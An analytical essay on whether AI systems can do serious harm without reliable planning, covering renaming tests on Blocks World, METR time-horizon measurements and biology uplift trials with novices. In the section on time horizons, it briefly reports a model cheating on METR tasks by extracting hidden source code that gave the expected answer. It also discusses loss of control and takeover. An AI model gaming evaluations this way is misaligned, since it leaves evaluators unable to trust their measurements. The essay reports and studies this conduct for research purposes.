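# Whether AI harm requires reliable planning competence

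## The claim that a system which cannot plan is not dangerous

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether such programs can plan, and this question has become part of the debate about how dangerous they are. Planning competence is the ability to produce a sequence of actions that reaches a goal when carried out, accounting for how one step affects another. Reliability is the share of attempts at a task that succeed.

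Some critics think language models plan so badly that fears of serious harm from them are misplaced. That conclusion follows only if serious harm requires a system that plans reliably, a premise the critics seldom state.

### Approximate retrieval and the renaming test

Much of the case against language models' planning ability comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what the models do as "approximate retrieval". He argues that a language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model therefore can't guarantee to return even a memorised answer whole, and it readily mixes pieces of different ones. He thinks this explains both the models' inventiveness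 and their "hallucinations", which are fluent but false statements. He denies that they derive answers by search or proof.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) base part of their argument in *Position* on computing time. A model takes the same time to produce each word, however hard the question. If it is asked whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it begins its yes or no as promptly as it would for a trivial question, although no procedure can settle every such case in a fixed time. Letting the model write out intermediate steps loosens this constraint, because it can then use more words on harder problems. Kambhampati and his colleagues reply that this changes the question put to the model.

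Kambhampati also distinguishes planning knowledge from the work of assembling it into a plan that someone can execute, two things that people tend to confuse. Planning knowledge includes which actions exist, what each requires and brings about, and what standard recipes and past plans look like. A model can produce a sensible-looking wedding plan because it was trained on many of them, and nobody notices that the caterer needs a head count before the replies are due, because nobody tries to carry the plan out. Kambhampati grants language models a good deal of the knowledge and very little of the assembly, but he allows that assembly may be unnecessary if the model has seen a past case that closely matches the problem.

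To find out which of the two explained the models' successes, his group used Blocks World, a standard exercise in automated planning. The model reads a description of some coloured blocks, a small set of permitted moves and a target arrangement, and must list moves that lead to the target. The researchers then renamed the objects and actions without changing the structure of any problem. Ordinary planning software treats names as arbitrary labels, so the change did not affect it. Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of 600 renamed ones when the prompt contained no worked example. With one worked example, it solved 206 and 26. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, without an example, solved 356 of the ordinary problems and none of the renamed ones.

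These scores are history, and newer models plan better. But the result is worth weighing, because people still cite it. If GPT-4 had been searching for plans, new names should have cost it little, so the collapse is good evidence that it leaned on familiar wording. It is much weaker evidence about danger. Nobody who wants help with a fraud has to disguise the vocabulary of the task, so the score that bears on harm is the one in ordinary words, and there Claude 3 Opus was already succeeding more often than not. (Blocks World is also an easy case. Across a wider set of planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans would have run without errors and reached the goal.)

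Kambhampati wrote in a footnote to an essay that if GPT-4 "ever goes rogue", "you can stymie it by throwing a simple planning problem at it!" He calls the remark tongue-in-cheek, as he did in an earlier version of the essay, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. His serious view is close to the opposite. He and his colleagues find the rush to build agents concerning because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

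An agent here is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that its outputs are actions as well as text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines agents as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight". *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, describes them as systems that can "plan, reason, and use tools". An agent that can't plan fits the first definition but not the second, and this is the kind of agent that worries Kambhampati.

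### Who draws the inference in earnest

Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, makes this claim. In 2024 he and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt published a study of "emergent" abilities, the skills that larger models seem to acquire without specific training. They attributed these to in-context learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt), together with memory and fluency. The press release, University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". In it, Tayyar Madabushi describes the fear that larger models "might acquire hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning", and dismisses it because his group's tests found no complex reasoning of that kind. *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar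 Madabushi, 2025) makes the same argument to policymakers.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that the label "stochastic parrot", for models that merely emit likely words, undersells the technology. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, though the number most likely to follow "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is 11. The model can therefore extrapolate from its training as the prompt directs. The paper argues, citing the renaming test among other evidence, that models can't apply a general principle to unfamiliar material, and concludes that "fears of uncontrollable emergence of agency are allayed".

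Some argue that a model with weak planning has no agency because it needs a person to show or tell it what to do, and so will not start projects of its own. Even if this is right, it rules out only the model as a source of dangerous aims, and the person giving the instructions may already have such aims.

The Bath and Darmstadt researchers defend a narrower claim than the press release's "safe". Tayyar Madabushi thinks the threat that machine-written fake news poses to democracies "cannot be overstated". Iryna Gurevych, who led the 2024 study, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". So both accept that a system which can't reason its way through a new problem may do grave harm, and Tayyar Madabushi rules out only an existential threat. The 2025 paper does not cover agentic AI or claim that all future AI is harmless, as its conclusion states. Leaving out agents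 is an important gap because they combine poor planning with the power to act, which makes them the hard case for the argument.

The economics writer Noah Smith reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), he went through the ways humanity might end, from nuclear war to engineered disease, and found "no plausible mechanism" by which a language model could cause any of them, because the models only talk, and only when someone prompts them. He set aside whether they can plan, on the ground that arguments about what it means to "plan" soon turn into old philosophical disputes. He thought a model could probably teach terrorists to make weapons, but no better than a search engine could, and he hoped its errors would lead them to blow themselves up. That argument is about how much a model adds to what people can already find, and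 it could hold regardless of how well the model plans.

Smith has since changed his mind. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) still thinks he was probably right about the models of early 2023, but says he missed that they could write code, and could do so from start to finish as agents. He now worries most about a person using AI to release engineered viruses. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, published in August 2026, he puts the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation at about 10%, "off the top of my head". In *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) present this risk as the most pressing issue facing the species.

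Smith's change of mind does not refute the view that harm requires planning. In his scenarios, a human wants to kill, and the model designs the viruses and either finds a laboratory to make them or writes the program that breaks into one. All of this work takes a lot of competence. Smith became more afraid because he came to think the models were more capable, and someone who believed that only capable planners are dangerous could have become more afraid for the same reason.

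### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. Language models lack reliable planning competence.
2. An AI system can do serious harm only if it has reliable planning competence.
3. Therefore language models cannot do serious harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the public dispute has been about premise 1, but it would be more useful to dispute premise 2. Premise 1 describes particular models at a particular time, so anyone who relies on it has to recheck it with every release. Premise 2 is a claim about how harm comes about. If it's true, evidence of a lasting limit on planning would be lasting reassurance, but otherwise a model that never gets better at Blocks World might still be dangerous.

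The plausibility of premise 2 depends heavily on what "serious harm" means. It could mean any grave harm, including one death or one ruined company. It could also mean only mass casualties, or only takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people can't win back. The risk analyst Seth Baum has examined this last outcome for language models. Premise 2 is most plausible for takeover, since people would presumably resist, and overcoming resistance over a long period seems to require planning. It is hard to believe if any grave harm counts, because a faulty medical device can kill a patient without planning anything.

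If premise 2 covers only takeover, the argument supports only the conclusion that language models can't take over. To support the much broader claim that they are "not very dangerous", one would have to show that the other harms are small or need planning too.

The claim is also ambiguous about whether the model itself has to do the planning, or whether it is enough that planning happens somewhere among the people and machines involved. Kambhampati and colleagues propose an LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model suggests candidate plans, separate software checks each one against a formal description of the problem, and the criticisms go back to the model until a candidate passes. The resulting plans can carry a guarantee of correctness, although on their view the model never plans at all. Kambhampati notes that a knowledgeable person can act as the checker without meaning to, by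 prompting until the answer comes out right, and he says the credit then belongs to the person. That is fair in a dispute about machine intelligence, but it hardly matters to the question of harm, because the process still produces a working plan.

So the argument has a problem on either reading of premise 2. If someone or something other than the model can do the planning, premise 2 is easier to believe, at least for deliberate harm, but premise 1 no longer supports the conclusion, because a model that plans badly may have a user who plans well. If the model itself must do the planning, the conclusion follows, but premise 2 is true only if a model that plans badly can't be of serious use to someone who plans well.

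GPT-4 is an unreliable planner, solving only about one in three Blocks World problems. Whether that success rate is reassuring depends on the consequences of a failure and on whether anyone can try again.

### Three classes of risk

Testing premise 2 requires a list of the harms people worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and these relate to planning in quite different ways.

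In malicious use, a person sets out to do harm with the system's help. The Report's examples include scams, fraud, blackmail, non-consensual intimate imagery, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. In all these cases, a human has a goal and may well have a plan.

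Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses the term differently, to mean the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The Report's examples are disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy, such as weakened critical thinking and trusting AI output too readily. These harms build up from many people's ordinary use and can arise without any person or AI system intending them.

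Premise 2 applies to one kind of malfunction but not the other. The first kind is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. This is close to takeover, and premise 2 fits it better than anything else on the list. On evidence published before December 2025, the Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The second kind is unreliability, which includes fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice. The Report rates this risk as higher with agents, because they act on their own and people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Here premise 2 gets the relation between planning competence and harm backwards, since the harm comes from the system's mistakes, and a better planner in the same job would, other things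 equal, do less of it.

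## What reliable planning competence is, and how much of it current systems have

Specialists in automated planning have an exact definition of a planning problem, which shows what a language model must do to count as a planner. Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, list five components: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a transition function T that gives the new state after an action, the initial state, and the goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that leads from the initial state to a goal state, where each action is applied to the state left by the previous one, so that sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ).

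The hard part of planning is chaining actions in an order that works. In Blocks World, picking up the red block is a sensible move towards many arrangements, but it is impossible while the blue block sits on top. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) uses "myopic" for problems that a solver can finish by taking familiar steps in order, and "planning" for problems that require looking ahead, tracking the changing state and backing out of dead ends. Most real jobs involve both, so a high score on realistic tasks reflects a mix of planning competence and ordinary know-how.

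Real jobs also involve uncertainty that the definition leaves out. An agent working on a company's servers can't see their whole state and doesn't know for certain what each command will do, so it has to detect when a plan has failed and make another. Aghzal and colleagues criticize most planning benchmarks for omitting this, and warn that a strong score on them doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

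Reliability should be judged against human performance. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023), 39 of the 50 people tested on Blocks World (78%) came up with a valid plan. If reliable planning meant never failing, people wouldn't have it either, yet they do plenty of planned harm.

### Three ceilings

The claim that language models can't plan reliably could refer to a ceiling on length, reliability or novelty. A system with a length ceiling handles short tasks but fails long ones. A system with a reliability ceiling can do tasks of any length but succeeds only some of the time. A system with a novelty ceiling succeeds only at variants of plans that people have already written down.

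A system can have any one of these without the other two. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, has only a length ceiling. Its plans are always valid and new names don't affect it, but it runs out of time or memory on big problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), it solved 234 of 360 problems, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each.

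A chess program's opening book is limited only by novelty. It can supply twenty faultless moves while the opponent stays within the book, but none once the opponent leaves it. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports a similar limit in a language model trained on planning problems. When researchers tested the model on a version of Blocks World with new names, none of its plans was valid, and it tended to answer with moves from the original game.

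Systems with only a reliability ceiling are harder to find. Such an assistant might, for example, misread one request in three but otherwise finish the job, however long or unfamiliar. Among measured systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 comes closest.

Kambhampati's retrieval view most directly predicts a novelty ceiling. It also predicts some unreliability, since a model can recall a stored plan with errors. It gives no special reason to expect a length ceiling, because a long plan that appears a thousand times in the training text should be easier to reconstruct than a short one that never appears. So evidence about the length of tasks models can complete counts against the retrieval view only to the extent that the tasks are new.

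### How errors compound

In practice, a limit on the length of tasks a system can complete is hard to tell apart from a limit on its reliability, because unreliable steps make long tasks fail. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step task therefore succeeds 37% of the time when p = 0.99 and 90% of the time when p = 0.999.

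The formula also gives the task length at which the chance of success falls to 50%, n = ln 0.5 / ln p. This is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 steps when p is 0.999, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. On a 500-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from under 1% to 61%. Someone who saw only the end results might mistake this lower error rate per step for a sudden gain in the ability to plan.

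All this assumes that any single error makes the plan fail. An agent that makes an error once in a hundred steps but corrects nine out of ten does as well as one that makes an uncorrected error once in a thousand. Recovery can therefore substitute for accuracy, and a test that requires a complete plan before any move can be tried doesn't measure recovery.

### The half-life model and Claude Opus 4.5

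Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and ran models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success against human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has even odds on a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself runs.

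In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. This is the continuous counterpart of pⁿ, the chance of completing n independent steps that each succeed with probability p. The agent's success rate then decays exponentially with task length t, as S(t) = 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any one failure fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

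Ord checked the 0.32 ratio against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first results, and found that it held within the margin of error. Later models fit the ratio less well. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), gives METR's two figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. METR tested all three models on its original suite of tasks.

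| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 19 | 15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 44 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 93 | 27 | 0.09 |

The half-life model overestimates the length of task that Opus 4.5 can complete 80% of the time by more than a factor of three. The model predicts 80% success on a 93-minute task, but a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, gives about 66%. On a ten-hour task, the half-life model predicts 24% and the curve gives 39%. So Opus 4.5 was worse at short tasks and better at long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. Its limit was closer to a ceiling on reliability than to one on task length. Some of the gap may be noise, since the suite had few long tasks. The Decoder reports that METR attributed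 the upper limit of its estimate, more than 20 hours, to limited data.

Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where k determines how the risk of failure changes during a task. A k of 1 is the half-life model, and a k below 1 means that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has gone without failing. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for the human testers.

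A k of 0.6 only partly explains Opus 4.5's 80% horizon. It predicts about 44 minutes, but the measured horizon was 27 minutes, which would require a k near 0.48. Ord had expected the reanalysis to show a more human-like k for this model and was "pretty puzzled" when it didn't.

Another explanation, which doesn't require agents to get safer as they go, is that tasks of the same length may differ in how hard they are for a model. If a model always solves half of the one-hour tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50%, even though chance plays no part in any attempt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of METR's type could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates that differ from task to task. It could equally come from tasks in which the risk rises or falls along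 the way. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is 0.09, well below a quarter. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025, so his retraction may have conceded too much.

Running each task several times gives better evidence. Zhao cites a count by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao's own analysis finds no sign that the risk of failure falls during a task, and for five leading models on the original suite it points towards a rising risk. The evidence for a rising risk is easier to dismiss than the simpler count of unanimous runs, because it depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. On METR's newer suite, the result also depends on whether the human completion times were measured or estimated.

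It changes what a horizon says about danger. A success rate of 80% sounds like a tool that lets its user down every fifth time. If most of the failures fall on the same tasks again and again, the tool is dependable on some jobs and useless on others, and a user who finds out which is which gets much better service than the average suggests. (The same fact limits what anyone gains by trying again, because repeating a task that the model always fails achieves nothing.)

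### How far the horizons have grown

In 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR, where she now works, had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). For Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring, METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours".

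METR stopped at 16 hours because measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. In a progress report a month later, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements, and that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices of method have also begun to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

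None of these doubts comes close to supporting the claim that models can do only short tasks. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than two and a half times o3's result from a year earlier. The doubts are mostly about how far above that level the models are.

The time horizon may not measure the right thing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR (2026) found its horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR rightly doesn't count this as doing the task, but finding and using such an exploit takes some of the competence that the test is supposed to measure. A lower horizon for a model that cheats is therefore poor evidence that the model is less capable.

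Horizons also vary so much between kinds of work that any single claim about how well AI plans will be wrong about most of them. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower, partly because the models' vision is poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

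### Planning problems, original and renamed

METR's tasks mix planning with programming knowledge, and some may resemble published work. Planning competitions are a purer test of planning and are closer to what the retrieval view is about.

The low scores of 2023 and 2024 were partly due to how researchers prompted the models. Sel and colleagues gave models worked examples of searching, including wrong turns and backtracking, and had them periodically restate the blocks' positions to keep track of them. With this help, and with no outside program to check the moves, models beat the human score on Blocks World. In related tests on other puzzles, examples with largely random searches worked almost as well, as long as each example ended at the goal. The models seem to have needed prompting to search more than they needed hints about where to look.

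Corrêa and colleagues tested several later models that had been trained to reason at length, without giving them any special search examples. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight problem types from the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. PlanBench, the usual test for language models, uses at most five blocks in its Blocks World problems, whereas the new set includes problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the whole set again. A revised version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026.

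| System | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern that GPT-4 showed in the earlier renaming test. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses 6% of its successes and still performs as well as a competition winner. Gemini's result contradicts the retrieval view if that view implies that success should collapse when the words change.

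GPT-5 also produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a problem about scheduling a lift. A system that was 99% accurate at each step and couldn't recover from errors would have about a one in 35 million chance of completing a plan that long. To have an even chance, it would need an error rate of roughly one step in 2,500. Lift problems are repetitive, which surely helps, but a system this accurate over so many steps doesn't have the kind of limit on plan length that people described in 2023.

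A defender of the retrieval view could still argue that Gemini has stored general methods instead of particular plans, so it can handle new problems only if they are of a familiar type. The problems were new, but the eight types were public, and Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often worked out the type from the structure alone. It regularly identified four of the eight, including Blocks World, despite the random names. In Blocks World it also tended to use a well-known method, unstacking everything onto the table and building the target from scratch.

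However, the scores don't support the idea that Gemini succeeded by recognising the problem types. Changing the names lowered its score by seven both on the four types it recognised (from 104 solved problems to 97) and on the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134). Following a general recipe also counts as planning by the field's own definition when the model applies it to a new arrangement of hundreds of blocks and gets every move right. Human planners rely on learned methods too. A benchmark built from past competitions can't show how a model would do on a type of problem for which nobody has published a method.

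Corrêa and colleagues also concede that language models use far more computing power than conventional planners and have no advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Neither point is very reassuring about harm, since a harmful plan seldom has to be the shortest one.

### The sceptics' answer

The best current case for doubting the models rests on their performance in real work. Ramez Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with records of how AI performs inside the companies that build it. On his figures, models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for vague or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's trend are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

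Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam attributes the discrepancy to real work being messier than benchmark tasks that a computer can mark, and that seems right.

But the same OpenAI records look different at a lower threshold. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. On the half-life model, a system that succeeds 46% of the time at one length should succeed only 21% of the time at double that length. So the puzzlingly shallow decline seen with Opus 4.5 also appears in ordinary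 work, where agents fail at some jobs that take a quarter of an hour and succeed at others that take most of a day. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and the rates vary widely between jobs, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The other weakness of current systems is judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own update of that month, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor,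 a computer scientist who welcomed the broader tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

These are serious objections, but they differ from the 2024 claim that models can't assemble valid plans. Aghzal and colleagues could still conclude in 2025 that language models were unsuited to planning on their own. That is now false for the best models on problems with a definite goal and known rules, so an argument for safety can no longer use the 2024 claim as a premise. Sceptics can still defend the view that current systems fail too often to be left unsupervised on messy work, and that they are poor at tasks where nobody can say exactly what success would be.

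The newer claim may last longer. Suppose that no model ever gets past 16 minutes of real work at 80% reliability. That ceiling would hamper a system that had to carry out a month-long scheme by itself much more than it would hamper a person who already has the scheme and wants help with 15 minutes of it at a time.

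## Help to people who do their own planning

A person who tries to do harm with a language model's help already has a goal and can keep to it for months. If an attempt fails, the person can notice, ask the model again and try something else. So the model only has to supply knowledge. That knowledge may include a stored plan, which is one that people have already written down and the model can reproduce without devising it.

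The view that models retrieve plans rather than make them gives little reassurance when users do their own planning. Even on Kambhampati's account, a model that never plans can still help someone carry out a plan, as long as an existing plan is suitable and the user can tell good advice from bad.

Whether users can do that is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have compared people who had models with people who didn't. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the other resources they would have had. As a ratio:

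U = (success rate with a model and the internet) ÷ (success rate with the internet alone)

A U of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio doesn't show how likely success is, since a rise from one in a million to four in a million is an uplift of 4. It also depends on what tools the comparison group can use. Anthropic, for example, measures the uplift from its models against what people could do with 2023 tools, when AI was much weaker. A comparison with today's tools would tend to give a smaller figure for the same model.

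### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

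The participants worked on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included things they didn't need. Their only training was safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who graded the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

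Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did slightly worse, with an uplift of 0.79, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it.

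The researchers had designed the trial for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. Both sets of estimates were too high for both groups, especially for the group with models. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

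Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison. It estimated the uplift on a typical task of this kind at 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. The upper end of that interval makes a fourfold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models hard to reconcile with the data, though a doubling is compatible with them.

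A modest uplift on each task could in principle become a large one over a whole project. If a project consists of three tasks in a row and a model multiplies the chance of success on each by 1.42, it multiplies the chance of finishing by 1.42³, or about 2.9. But Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence. One likely reason is that the same able and persistent people tend to succeed at every stage, with or without a model, so the gains don't multiply as they would if success on each task were independent.

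The participants with models got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the four tasks that followed a basic test of laboratory skill. Someone with more than the trial's eight weeks might turn that lead into finished work. A real attacker could also study in the evenings and ask people for advice, which the trial's rules forbade. But the participants didn't have to find premises, buy equipment or join the tasks into one project. For both reasons, the trial's success rates shouldn't be read as anyone's chance of making a weapon.

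### Where the models' help ran out

The models helped most with cell culture, which means keeping living cells growing and free of contamination. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

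Molecular cloning, in which participants joined pieces of DNA into a specified design, was the one task in which the group with models had a lower success rate. In the transcripts, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers about cloning. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

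The retrieval view predicts a similar result. The steps of cell culture are much the same in every laboratory, and many manuals describe them. In the cloning task, participants received 17 pieces of DNA and two target designs, and had to work out which pieces made which design. A manual can explain the cloning method but can't contain the answer to that particular problem. This difference between the tasks suggests, but does not establish, that the models were useful only to the extent that they had stored plans for the work.

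That conclusion is probably too simple. Most of the people without models also failed at cloning. Participants chose which tasks to spend their time on, and the researchers released the tasks on different dates, so Hong and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions about any single task. The wrong sequences may also come from how language models read text rather than from a failure to plan. Models read text in fragments of several letters, which makes them bad at copying and comparing long strings, something ordinary software does without error. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems, trained on biological data, that make far fewer mistakes of this type. Connecting a model to such a tool would change which tasks it can help with, without improving its planning.

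Later models have also done well at analysis when they hadn't memorized the answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published account of testing the model, includes an exercise set by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model received a small set of measurements on unpublished genetic sequences and had to predict how other sequences would behave, then design better ones. Dyno had already given the exercise to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. Anthropic reports that the model's average score beat three quarters of them on both parts and 90% on prediction, but didn't match the best person's on either.

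By the spring of 2026, the analysis of new data was no longer the limit of the models' usefulness. On current evidence, the novelty ceiling, if there is one, is in their judgement. Anthropic's outside experts found that the model preferred elaborate designs to simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and was poor at telling which plans were feasible.

### Novices on paper

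Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison without the laboratory and found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports tests of 57 people who were new to biology. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between questions with and without access to models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and most of them did one long coding task either with or without models. The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results can't be due to stronger models.

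The headline figure, that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. People with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. For example, on a test of practical virology, novices with models averaged 0.277, novices without them 0.051, and experts 0.222. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so these scores don't show that the novices had become their equals.

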